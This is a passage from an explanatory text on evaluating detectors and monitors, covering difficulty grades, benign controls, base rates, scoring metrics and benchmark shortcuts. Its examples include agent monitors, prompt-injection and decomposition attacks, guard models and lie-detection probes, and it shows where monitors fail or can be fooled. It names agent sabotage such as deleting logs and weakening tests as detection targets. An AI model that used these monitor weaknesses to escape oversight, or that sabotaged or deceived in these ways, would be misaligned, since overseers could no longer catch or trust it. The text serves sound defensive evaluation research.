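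A tester can limit the circularity by leaving the detector under test out of the panel and including detectors that work in different ways. The tester can also check the grades by splitting the panel in two. If monitors from one company rank the items in roughly the same order as monitors from another, the grades are more likely to hold for a third company's monitor. When the panel changes, so does the difficulty scale, and the tester has to link the old and new versions.

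Comparing the panel with an oracle also helps. If an item is easy for the oracle but hard for the panel, it contains a signal that current detectors fail to use. If it is hard for both, it may have a wrong label or contain too little evidence. In *MacrOData*, detectors trained with labels did much better than those trained without, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign of a lot of room for improvement.

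### Ordering by experts

Experts can rank types of cases by difficulty before anyone has run a detector. For example, they might rank deleting a log file as the easiest to spot, then weakening a test, then introducing a rare timing error. Such grades don't depend on a panel of detectors and are easy to explain to users. MonitoringBench (2026) is a difficulty-graded test set for monitors of coding agents.

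If experts compare cases in pairs, the tester can turn their judgements into a difficulty scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an expert judges case i harder than case j is 1/(1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ))), which is the item response formula with a discrimination of 1 and a second case in place of the detector. If eight of ten experts judge the timing error harder to spot than the weakened test, the estimated gap in difficulty is ln(8/2), or about 1.4. If the experts split evenly, the estimated gap is zero and the two cases belong in the same grade.

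The resulting scale measures experts' beliefs about difficulty, which may mainly reflect what is hard for people. A butterfly expert would find the viceroy easy, for example, but all 525 classifiers got most viceroys wrong. Anyone who didn't know how CLIP works would also struggle to predict its apparent confusion over shared words. Experts who have read many transcripts that monitors got wrong will probably make better predictions, but their grades then depend on those monitors, much like the grades from a panel.

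Kinds of case also tend to differ in ways other than difficulty, as with AutoMonitor-Bench's three categories, where the monitors' results did not follow the intended order. The tester should therefore record the experts' order before running any detectors and compare it with the detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. If most detectors catch a smaller share of the cases at each step toward the hardest kind, the kinds can serve as grades. If the order differs between detectors, it is better to report the rate for each kind separately, without presenting the kinds as levels of difficulty.

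## Benign items, base rates and scores

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the benign items used to test it. If a tester replaces them with benign items that look more suspicious, the detector gives more false alarms, and its user has to raise the alarm threshold to get back to the old rate. The detector then misses more of the same signals.

A monitor with a d′ of 3 catches 75% of signals at a false alarm rate of 1%. If the benign transcripts scored one standard deviation higher on average, its d′ would fall to 2 and it would catch only 37% at the same false alarm rate, just as if the signals had become weaker. If only 10% of the benign transcripts were suspicious enough to score that much higher, the monitor would catch about 66%, and more than half of its false alarms would come from that 10%.

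### Random, suspicious and matched items

The simplest benign items are random samples of ordinary use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a detector of harmful prompts raised false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, averaged over seven collections. It raised none on programming and school mathematics, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the prompts in a collection of general instructions, depending on the language model it was built on. The average would have been higher with fewer collections like the mathematics one. Random items give a realistic false alarm rate only if they come from the kind of traffic the detector will monitor.

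Most random items are also too easy to reveal a detector's errors, so testers write benign items that look suspicious, such as a prompt asking how to "kill" a computer process. The detector in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had a false alarm rate of 4.8% on a set of such prompts.

Harmless items that look suspicious can also be graded. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes NotInject, a test set for prompt injection detectors. Its makers looked for words that are much more common in injection attacks than elsewhere, removed irrelevant ones, and had language models write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, with 113 sentences at each level. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. The 95% intervals are about 0.5% to 6% and 6% to 18%,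 so the rise is probably real. Two other guard models flagged none at any level, but a detector that hardly ever flags anything would get the same result, so these figures should be read alongside detection rates.

A matched control is a benign item made as similar as possible to an item with the signal. It prevents a detector from scoring well by recognising something that merely accompanies the signal. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give an example of this problem from AgentDojo, a collection of agent runs in which some tools return text with a planted instruction. Five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the runs where the agent obeyed the instruction and in none of the runs without an attack. A rule that flags any run containing one of the phrases has an AUC of 0.998.

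The same phrases occur in 94.7% of the runs where the agent received the instruction but the attack failed. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, the AUC is half of (1 + detection rate − false alarm rate). If the tester used the failed attacks as the benign items, the rule's AUC would be (1 + 0.996 − 0.947)/2, or 0.52. The rule is very good at detecting attempted attacks but almost useless for detecting whether the agent complied. A tester who wants to measure how well a detector identifies compliance needs the failed attacks as controls.

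Matched controls should also come from the same process as the items with the signal. AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, used a different template for each category. The text "2026" appears in 74% of its benign training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones, and many other words differ in the same way. A detector that only counts words had an AUC of 0.999 on this dataset. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia try to avoid this problem in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark for filters and jailbreak detectors, by paraphrasing every generated item to suppress traces of the model that wrote it.

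### The base rate and the share of correct alarms

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of the bad transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct, which is under 1%. On a test set in which half the transcripts are bad, 98.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

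The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's precision. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that a transcript is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. Here that ratio is 90, so an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 90 to 9,999. Even with a perfect detection rate, precision would still be about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one benign transcript in 11,000.

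Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still don't clearly understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. Tests of agent monitors do little to clarify this. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' transcripts. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% were failures, and warns that precision would be much lower in real use. A detector that flagged every run in that set would have had a precision of 87%.

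A test set doesn't need a realistic base rate, which would require thousands of benign items for every bad one. The tester can measure D and F on any mixture and put them into the formula with a different value of b, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does. This works if the detector scores each item independently of the others. Emmott's anomaly detectors learned from the data they were searching, so changing the frequency of anomalies could also change the detectors' scores.

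The formula also needs a false alarm rate measured on the right benign items. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple statistical model that uses data on which tools an agent called and how it behaved. The model caught 77% of attacks. The table shows the results if attacks make up 2% of all runs.

| Benign runs | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% deliberately difficult | 19.2% | 7.6% |
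| Deliberately difficult only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing ordinary runs with difficult ones lowers precision as much as cutting the base rate from 2% to about 0.6%. A benchmark should therefore report false alarm rates separately for each kind of benign item, so users can weight the rates to match their own traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns against calculating precision from deliberately difficult items alone, and recommends reporting it for a range of base rates, since nobody knows the true rate precisely.

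*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests changing the base rate. Attacks may be rare among all conversations but much more common among requests to transfer large sums. A defence that checks only those requests raises fewer false alarms, and the remaining ones may be acceptable if the check is just a phone call.

### How many benign items a claim needs

A detector can raise no false alarms in a test and still have a false alarm rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent benign items would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 benign items without a false alarm to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. With one false alarm, the tester would need about 4,700 items. In general, if there are no false alarms in n items, the tester can claim with 95% confidence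 that the rate is below about 3/n.

In the example with a million transcripts, half the alarms would be correct only if the false alarm rate were about 0.009%. Showing that a monitor achieves this would take roughly 33,000 benign transcripts with no false alarms, and few benchmarks have nearly that many. The word-counting detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDrift flagged none of 825 benign runs, but its actual false alarm rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, its precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of runs were attacks, and below 2% if one run in 10,000 were an attack.

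The benign items have to be independent samples of the relevant traffic, not variations on a few templates. The tester also has to fix the alarm threshold beforehand. If the tester raises the threshold until no false alarms remain, the calculation no longer applies, and the tester needs new benign items to check the false alarm rate.

Setting a threshold requires many benign items as well. With 500 of them, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the five that score highest. A 0.1% rate corresponds to less than one item in 500, so setting that threshold reliably takes a larger set. All grades of signal can usually share the same benign items, so the tester has to collect them only once.

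### What each score rewards

Testers commonly report one of five scores. Average precision, also called the area under the precision–recall curve, is the mean precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more of the signals. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| Score | What it rewards | Changes with the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Ranking signals above benign items, at all thresholds | No |
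| Average precision | Ranking signals above benign items, mainly at the top | Yes |
| Precision | Being right when raising an alarm | Yes |
| F1 | Precision and detection together | Yes |
| Detection at a fixed false alarm rate | Catching signals within a limit on false alarms | No |

For the monitor in the example above, F1 falls from 0.94 on the half-and-half test set to 0.02 on the million transcripts, while g-mean squared is the same on both. All five scores depend on which benign items the tester chose.

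A detector that flags one blatant case and nothing else has a precision of 100%, so precision alone rewards caution. F1 prevents this by including the detection rate, but it can reward flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the test items contain the signal. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark on faults in computer systems, has such a test set, so it also reports the share of incidents that a model flags and marks the model as degenerate if that share is below 15% or above 85%.

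Many researchers recommend average precision over the AUC for rare signals. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes some of their reasons. Average precision gives more weight to thresholds at which the detector flags few items, not, contrary to a common claim, to the signals themselves. A user may want that weighting, but then the user's limited capacity for alarms justifies the choice. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the two measures can rank detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross, and that estimates of the precision–recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and signals rare.

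Results from Abbasi and colleagues include a case where the two measures disagree. They compared a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a statistical model that uses ten simple features such as run length. The language model was given AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

| Score | AlignmentCheck | Ten simple features |
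|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average precision if 2% are attacks | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Detection rate at the chosen threshold | 77% | 80% |
| False alarm rate at the chosen threshold | 17% | 28% |

AlignmentCheck has the better AUC and far fewer false alarms at a threshold meant to catch about 80% of attacks. The simple model has the better average precision, which suggests that it is more reliable among the few runs it scores as most suspicious. A user who can review only a handful of runs should probably prefer the simple model, while a user who needs to catch most attacks should prefer AlignmentCheck.

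A small gain in detection can also be outweighed by the extra false alarms that come with it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The ensemble's detection rate was about 6% higher in relative terms, but its false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's.

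The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is usually the best score for a graded benchmark. Because the false alarm rate is the same at every grade, a drop in detection from one grade to the next shows the effect of the weaker signal. For example, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports the share of AI-written survey answers caught when at most a chosen share of real respondents are wrongly flagged. It also considers a reviewer who checks only the ten most suspicious respondents. About 29% of these are AI if 5% of all respondents are, and 67% if half are.

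Users may also care about speed and cost. Waibl and colleagues compared 28 systems on detection, false alarms, delay and price, and found two results that no single score would have shown. For ordinary harmful content, the best specialised filters detected about as much as leading general models (95% against 94%) at roughly a tenth of the cost, with false alarm rates of at most 2%. For attempts to get around a model's safeguards, the general models were more accurate but 10 to 50 times as expensive.

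### A unified misuse benchmark

An alarm can be correct but come too late, for example after an agent has sent private data to an outsider. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore tests both whether and when monitors raise an alarm. The benchmark covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and prompt injections, which arrive in text that a tool returns to the agent.

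The benchmark has 6,219 transcripts. The requests and planted instructions come from existing datasets. A language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote most of the agents' messages and made up the results of their tool calls, so no real system was involved.

| Part | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 582 | 583 |
| Decomposition with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 | Shares the 583 above |
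| Refusals of decomposition attacks | None | 1,644 |
| Prompt injection | 1,881 | 947 |

Some benign transcripts match the harmful ones more closely than others. Those for decomposition are ordinary multi-step tasks. Those for prompt injection contain a planted instruction, as the harmful ones do, but the agent ignores it. The refusals are the closest match, because each is a copy of a harmful transcript up to the point where the agent declines to continue.

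Diluting transcripts with harmless requests changed the AUC by at most 0.012 and lowered detection rates by one to five percentage points when Gemma was the monitor. These figures may understate the effect, because the diluted transcripts average 42 messages and the benign ones 28, and greater length alone makes an alarm more likely.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step, and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal, defined as its first tool call at or after committing to that goal. The agent usually commits by announcing in a message what it is about to do.

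In one transcript with messages numbered 0 to 71, the agent prepares harmful material at message 14 but doesn't use it. It commits to using the material at message 25, commits to the final goal at message 67, and acts at message 68. The window therefore runs from 25 to 68, which is unusually long compared with the median of 10 messages for decomposition and 2 for prompt injection.

The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. It gets no credit for a first flag at message 14, even if it also flags message 25, because in deployment the first flag would already have stopped the agent. The interval score is the share of harmful transcripts on which the monitor gets credit. The alarm threshold must also be set so that the monitor raises a flag anywhere in at most 10% of benign transcripts.

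Raising the threshold can increase the interval score, but not the detection rate. Suppose a monitor gives message 10 a suspicion score of 4, message 20 a score of 6 and message 30 a score of 9, and the window runs from message 25 to message 35. With a threshold of 5, the first flag is at message 20, which is too early, but with a threshold of 8 it is at message 30 and earns credit. Pramod and colleagues report the best detection rate and the best interval score that each monitor can reach within the 10% limit, so the two figures may come from different thresholds.

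### Good detection and poor timing

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Some were action-framed, meaning the prompt asked whether the agent's own action was harmful. Others were content-framed, meaning they judged the intent of the requests or of the whole conversation. The table shows four monitors, all using Gemma. Each cell gives the AUC, detection rate and interval score.

| Monitor | Decomposition | Prompt injection |
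|---|---|---|
| Action-framed, reads one message | 0.90, 78%, 33% | 0.92, 82%, 62% |
| Action-framed, reads everything so far | 0.95, 94%, 43% | 0.99, 99.7%, 95% |
| Action-framed, reads selected quotes | 0.95, 93%, 50% | 0.99, 99.5%, 90% |
| Content-framed, reads everything so far | 0.96, 96%, 17% | 0.52, none, none |

On prompt injection, the content-framed monitor was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. It gave 63% of the benign transcripts the highest possible score, so any threshold that allows alarms at all produces a false alarm rate of at least 63%. As with the five phrases in AgentDojo, both classes contain a planted instruction, so a monitor that reacts to suspicious text can't separate them. Asking about the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.99. A company that wants to know about every attempted injection might still find some of the content-framed monitor's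 alarms useful, but they don't show whether the agent complied.

On decomposition attacks, monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at detecting the attack. Interval scores ranged from 14% to 50% for most monitors in the main comparison, and almost all the lost credit came from early flags. The researchers read 21 of these flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a clear mistake by the monitor. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The content-framed monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. If only flags on the agent's messages count, its score rises from 17% to 41%.

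The labels are uncertain. Claude Opus 5, a language model, marked where harm begins in the decomposition transcripts, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 cases. The low interval scores therefore reflect disagreement about when preparation becomes harm as well as the monitors' poor judgement.

The scores are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the test results. When they set it beforehand from 58 benign transcripts, the score of the action-framed monitor that reads everything fell from 43% to 21%, while the score of the one that reads a single message stayed at 33%. A user who must choose a threshold in advance might therefore prefer the simpler, single-message monitor on this measure.

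Coarse scores also limit the false alarm rates at which a monitor can be tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a whole-number score from 1 to 10. On decomposition, a threshold of 9 produced about 14% false alarms and a threshold of 10 produced none, so its reported detection rate of 55% is actually its rate at zero observed false alarms. For most of the other models, the researchers averaged five scores per message, which allows finer thresholds.

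A 10% limit on the false alarm rate is generous. Among a million transcripts with 100 bad ones, a monitor at that limit would raise about 100,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 bad transcripts. The researchers also tried a 2% limit. For the three main monitors using Gemma, no threshold met the 2% limit in five of the six combinations of monitor and misuse type.

### Requests that the agent refuses

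To test whether a monitor reacts to harmful actions or to harmful-sounding requests, Pramod and colleagues made three versions of each of 548 decomposition transcripts. The agent refuses at its first harmful step, at the final goal or at a random point between them. If it refuses at the first harmful step, it never does anything harmful, so every flag counts as a false alarm.

Action-framed monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, although their thresholds allowed false alarms on only 10% of ordinary benign transcripts. The content-framed monitor flagged 82% to 99% of them on nearly all models. In deployment, many of these alarms would interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers when the agent was about to refuse anyway.

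Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors don't understand refusals. This fits the content-framed monitor, which usually scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a request looks like fraud, a monitor looking for bad intent may treat the explanation as confirmation. The action-framed monitors almost never flagged the refusal. They flagged the earlier part copied from the harmful transcript, when a monitor reading along could not have predicted the refusal. These are largely the same early flags that lowered the interval scores.

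Whether alarms about requests the agent refused should count as false alarms depends on what the company wants to find. The user asked for help with something harmful, and the researchers accept that this is grounds for suspicion. But an alarm about a refused request prevents no harm, and it takes up time that reviewers could spend on cases where the agent complied.

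## Checking the benchmark itself

A detection curve can rise smoothly even if the detector never detects the signal itself. Suppose a tester hides up to 16 lines of sabotage in code changes but doesn't keep the total length of the changes constant. Changes with more sabotage are then longer, so a rule that only counts lines flags more of them at each higher grade, and its curve may look just like a good monitor's.

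### Six checks

A tester can catch this kind of mistake by checking the benchmark before using it to compare detectors.

| Check | The benchmark fails if |
|---|---|
| Run detectors on items at zero strength | They flag more of these than of untouched benign items |
| Compare the curves of different kinds of detector | Detection doesn't rise with strength, or rises for only one kind |
| Try trivial rules, such as counting words | A rule does nearly as well as the detectors |
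| Show a detector only the parts that should be irrelevant | It does clearly better or worse than chance |
| Ask independent raters to label the items | They often disagree with the tester's labels |
| Draw a fresh set of items | The detectors' ranking changes |

Items at zero strength contain nothing to detect, so a detector should flag them only at its false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor flags 4 of 200 untouched transcripts, but 18 of 200 that a language model rewrote without adding sabotage. The difference is too large to be chance, so the monitor is probably reacting to the rewriting. If so, its detection rates at the weak grades will also be too high.

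Some detectors can't pick up the signal at any strength, so one flat curve doesn't mean the benchmark has failed. It is more worrying if detection rises only for monitors from the same company as the model that wrote the items, because those monitors may be recognising that model's style.

Trivial rules take little effort to try, and Emmott's distance from the mean is a good one for numerical data. For text, the tester can train a simple classifier on word counts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that such a classifier had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on collections of toxic text and jailbreaks. A sophisticated detector with an AUC of 0.95 on these collections may therefore have learned little more than which words to look for. A trivial rule may legitimately do well on an easy grade, since blatant cases are often simple to describe, but it should not do well on the harder grades.

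A tester can check for irrelevant clues by giving a detector only the task description, without the agent's actions. With 200 items with each label, a detector that learns nothing from the description will usually have an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. A result far below 0.5 is also a failure, because the description then predicts the label in reverse.

Raters should not know the tester's labels. Their raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most items are benign. If two raters each flag a random 10% of items, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two raters agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre. At the weakest grades, raters may miss the signal for the same reasons detectors do, so the tester can show them where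 the signal should be and ask whether it is there.

Testing on a newly drawn set of items shows whether a ranking depends on luck. Suppose two monitors have true detection rates of 70% and 75%. With 100 items and independent errors, the worse monitor will come out ahead in about one draw in five. If many items are variants of the same original, the tester has to draw new originals, because new variants of the old ones would still reflect the luck of the first draw.

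The unit of counting can affect a score as much as the sample drawn. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines test sets for guards, which are detectors that approve or block an agent's action before it happens. On one set, a guard called TS-Guard had an F1 of 0.90 when every step counted equally, but 0.72 when every run did. Harmful runs had 7.3 steps on average and harmless ones 1.7, so counting by step gave harmful runs much more weight. Counting by run slightly raised the mean of the guard's detection rate and true negative rate, from 0.75 to 0.78, so the lower F1 doesn't mean the guard was worse at telling harmful runs from harmless ones.

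### Traces of planting

Planted items often differ from benign ones in ways the tester didn't intend, because the tester made them differently. They may be longer or shorter, contain phrases overused by the model that wrote them, or have the signal in a predictable place.

Length was a strong clue to which runs were attacks in LinuxArena, a benchmark in which AI agents work in live software environments and some of them carry out attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 176 attacks and 400 honest runs from its public sample, after removing duplicates. The attacks tended to use shorter commands, and ranking the runs by average command length alone gave an AUC of 0.91. In one part of the sample, where people wrote the attacks and a language model produced the honest runs, the number of actions alone gave an AUC of 0.95.

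A detector doesn't necessarily use every available clue. LinuxArena's monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of about 0.90 among runs with similar command lengths, where length alone reached only 0.61. The monitor was evidently responding to something besides length. But if counting lines is nearly enough to solve a benchmark, the results can't show how much better the monitor is than a line count.

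A detector can guess where misbehaviour begins better than chance, even when the tester chooses the starting step at random. *StepShield* (2026) uses a language model to write agent runs of 3 to 20 steps, and the prompt for a misbehaving run specifies the step at which the misbehaviour should begin. *StepShield* draws this step at random from the second to the second-last. Short runs offer only early steps, so the second step comes up most often. If the model follows its instructions, a detector that always names step two will be right in 19% of the misbehaving runs, compared with 12% for one that picks a step at random.

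Combining existing datasets can also leave clues to which dataset each prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a classifier that used a language model's internal features to identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If most of the malicious prompts come from some datasets and most of the benign ones from others, a detector can learn to recognise the dataset rather than malicious content. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that detectors of malicious prompts had mainly learned instruction-like phrasing and trigger words.

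Holding out a whole source from training can reveal such shortcuts. For test items based on AgentDojo, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a rule that records, for each tool, whether most calls to it were unsafe. Its F1 was 0.90 when the training and test items came from the same domains. On a domain left out of training, its F1 was 0.50, compared with 0.45 for flagging every step. The usual random split would have missed this drop because it puts the same tools in both the training and test sets.

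### Does the detector use the trace?

A tester can find out whether a detector relies on a trace by changing the trace and leaving the rest of the item alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with a tag containing the word INFORMATION, which AgentDojo's attack templates place around the planted text. The tag appears in all 352 unsafe steps but only 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. That gap alone doesn't show that the guard relies on the tag, because steps with the tag also differ in their requests, histories and risks.

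The researchers therefore chose 32 safe and 32 unsafe steps with the tag and made several versions of each. One had a different tag that described the text as untrusted external content, another replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code, and a placebo changed only the spacing. Haiku can give different answers to the same input, so the researchers ran every version three times and shuffled the order of the calls.

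| Version | Safe steps that Haiku blocked |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Different tag | 36% |
| Meaningless tool name | 76% |
| Different spacing | 50% |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, but its false alarm rate depended heavily on details that have little to do with safety. Changing the tag changed the rate by 17 percentage points. The gap between safe steps with and without the tag was 74 points, so most of that gap probably has other causes. The same edits hardly affected GPT-5.6 Luna, so a shortcut in a benchmark can affect one guard and not another.

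Such edits are good evidence of an error by the guard only if the correct label stays the same. The new tag makes it clearer that the text comes from outside, and an unfamiliar tool name may justify caution. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't ask human raters whether the edited steps were equivalent to the originals, so they describe the effect as sensitivity to these edits and don't claim that the guard was wrong.

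### Lie detectors that follow the prompt

Some lie detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Three models answered about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default.

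Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came with a prompt that assigned a character, and every true answer came with the ordinary prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. The AUC of one probe, which works by asking the model whether it has just lied, fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning that it usually rated the true answer as less honest than the false one.

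To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers built tests in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes had AUCs below 0.4 on this test, so those probes seem to have learned to detect whether the model follows instructions. The exception did well on this test but badly on others.

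Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer falsely. It had an AUC of 0.98 when both answers followed the same character prompt. This supports their diagnosis, but passing such tests rules out only the clues that someone thought to test. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses a question about lying was nearly perfect on all three tests of this kind, yet its AUC was 0.17 when the prompts were the same, so some other clue must have distorted its scores.

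Other work points to the same confusion between lying and the circumstances in which testers produce lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that some probes detect a prompt that calls for deception, whether or not the model deceives. Such a probe might still be useful for flagging those prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that probes often raised false alarms on honest uses of false statements, such as sarcasm, rehearsing a scene or translating someone else's lie.

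### One line of code

Researchers in time series anomaly detection have known about such problems for years. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the field's most popular test data, from Yahoo, NASA (the spacecraft readings that Hundman and colleagues used), the company Numenta and a collection called OMNI. They found four flaws and argued that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

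The flaw that attracted the most attention was triviality. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB code can solve it with basic operations such as means and differences. For the Yahoo data, their line flags a point x when its jump from the previous point is large enough:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u·m + c·s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a window of k points, and u is 0 or 1. A second version counts only upward jumps. In the simplest form, u and c are zero, so the line flags every jump larger than b. Wu and Keogh used a computer search to find values of k, c and b for each series.

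| Part of the Yahoo data | Series | Solved with b alone | Solved with any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 67 | 30 | 44 |
| A2 | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| A3 | 100 | 84 | 98 |
| A4 | 100 | 39 | 77 |
| Total | 367 | 193 | 316 |

One line of code therefore solved 86.1% of the series, which is competitive with most published results on the data. NASA's series were often even easier. In about half of them, the anomaly changed the readings by orders of magnitude, and Wu and Keogh thought perhaps only 10% were at least mildly challenging.

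The search used the labels of the series it was solving, so the 86.1% isn't the score of a deployable detector. In a thread on *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* at Numenta's forum, one reader objected that the same line of code should have to work on all 58 of Numenta's series. The objection has some merit for the 123 Yahoo series that needed parameters besides b, but it matters much less for the other 193, where a single value of b separates the anomalies from everything else. The anomalies in those series have the largest jumps, so a detector that ranks points by jump size will put them at the top without tuning.

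### Density, labels and position

Wu and Keogh also objected to the density of anomalies. In three of the NASA series, one continuous anomaly made up more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others it made up at least a third. One OMNI series had 21 anomalies in a short stretch. Real anomalies are rare, and many detectors rely on this.

The labels were often wrong or arbitrary. In one NASA series, a reading freezes three times in almost the same way, but only one of these freezes is labelled. Numenta's data on New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day and a large protest. They also attributed the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. A detector that found only the unlabelled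 events would score zero, although it might be very good. *TimeInf* (2024) later reported more doubtful labels in such datasets.

Finally, many anomalies came near the end of a series, especially in the Yahoo data. Machines often run until they fail, so the recording stops soon after the fault. A detector that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right. Position also helps predict the answer in StepShield, but here the pattern has a natural cause.

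Together, the flaws make any score on these datasets hard to interpret. A perfect F1 would be suspicious because some labels are wrong, and a decades-old method might reach an F1 of 0.9. Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon all four collections. A 2024 survey by Correia, Goos and colleagues, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, also found at least one fundamental flaw in the public datasets for series with several channels.

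### The UCR archive

Wu and Keogh built the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive as a replacement. They asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so they collected it themselves from fields such as medicine, sport, industry and robotics. *Is it worth it?* (2022) reports that the archive has 250 series, each with between 6,674 and 900,000 points. Every series starts with a normal stretch for training and has one anomaly later.

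Some of the anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, one series records a patient's pulse as pressure, which makes an irregular heartbeat hard to see. An electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows the irregular beat clearly, so Wu and Keogh knew where the anomaly was and that there was only one. They left out the electrocardiogram because it would have made the problem too easy.

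Most of the anomalies are artificial, but Wu and Keogh tried to make them plausible. In one case, they took a recording of the stronger right foot of a person with a limp and replaced one step with a step from the weak left foot. The person slowed down when turning around, so they included turns in both the training and test data to keep detectors from flagging a turn as the anomaly. Nine out of ten volunteers found the swapped step by eye, which suggests that the problem was hard but solvable.

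The archive's problems range from easy to very hard, and a few can still be solved with one line of code. Wu and Keogh kept these on purpose because some real faults are that simple. One industrial system, for instance, records missing data as −9999. But the archive has no scale of signal strength, so it can't be used to plot a detection curve.

Wu and Keogh put one anomaly in each series partly because anomalies are rare, but mainly to simplify the scoring. Their example is a pump that gets weaker every night for ten nights, causing ten anomalies. A detector that finds only the first anomaly and one that finds only the last have both found one in ten, but the first detector would have saved nine more batches of the product. With one anomaly per series, a detector only has to name the most likely location, which is either right or wrong, and its final score is the share of series it gets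 right. Guessing rarely works, because the anomaly never takes up more than 4.9% of a series.

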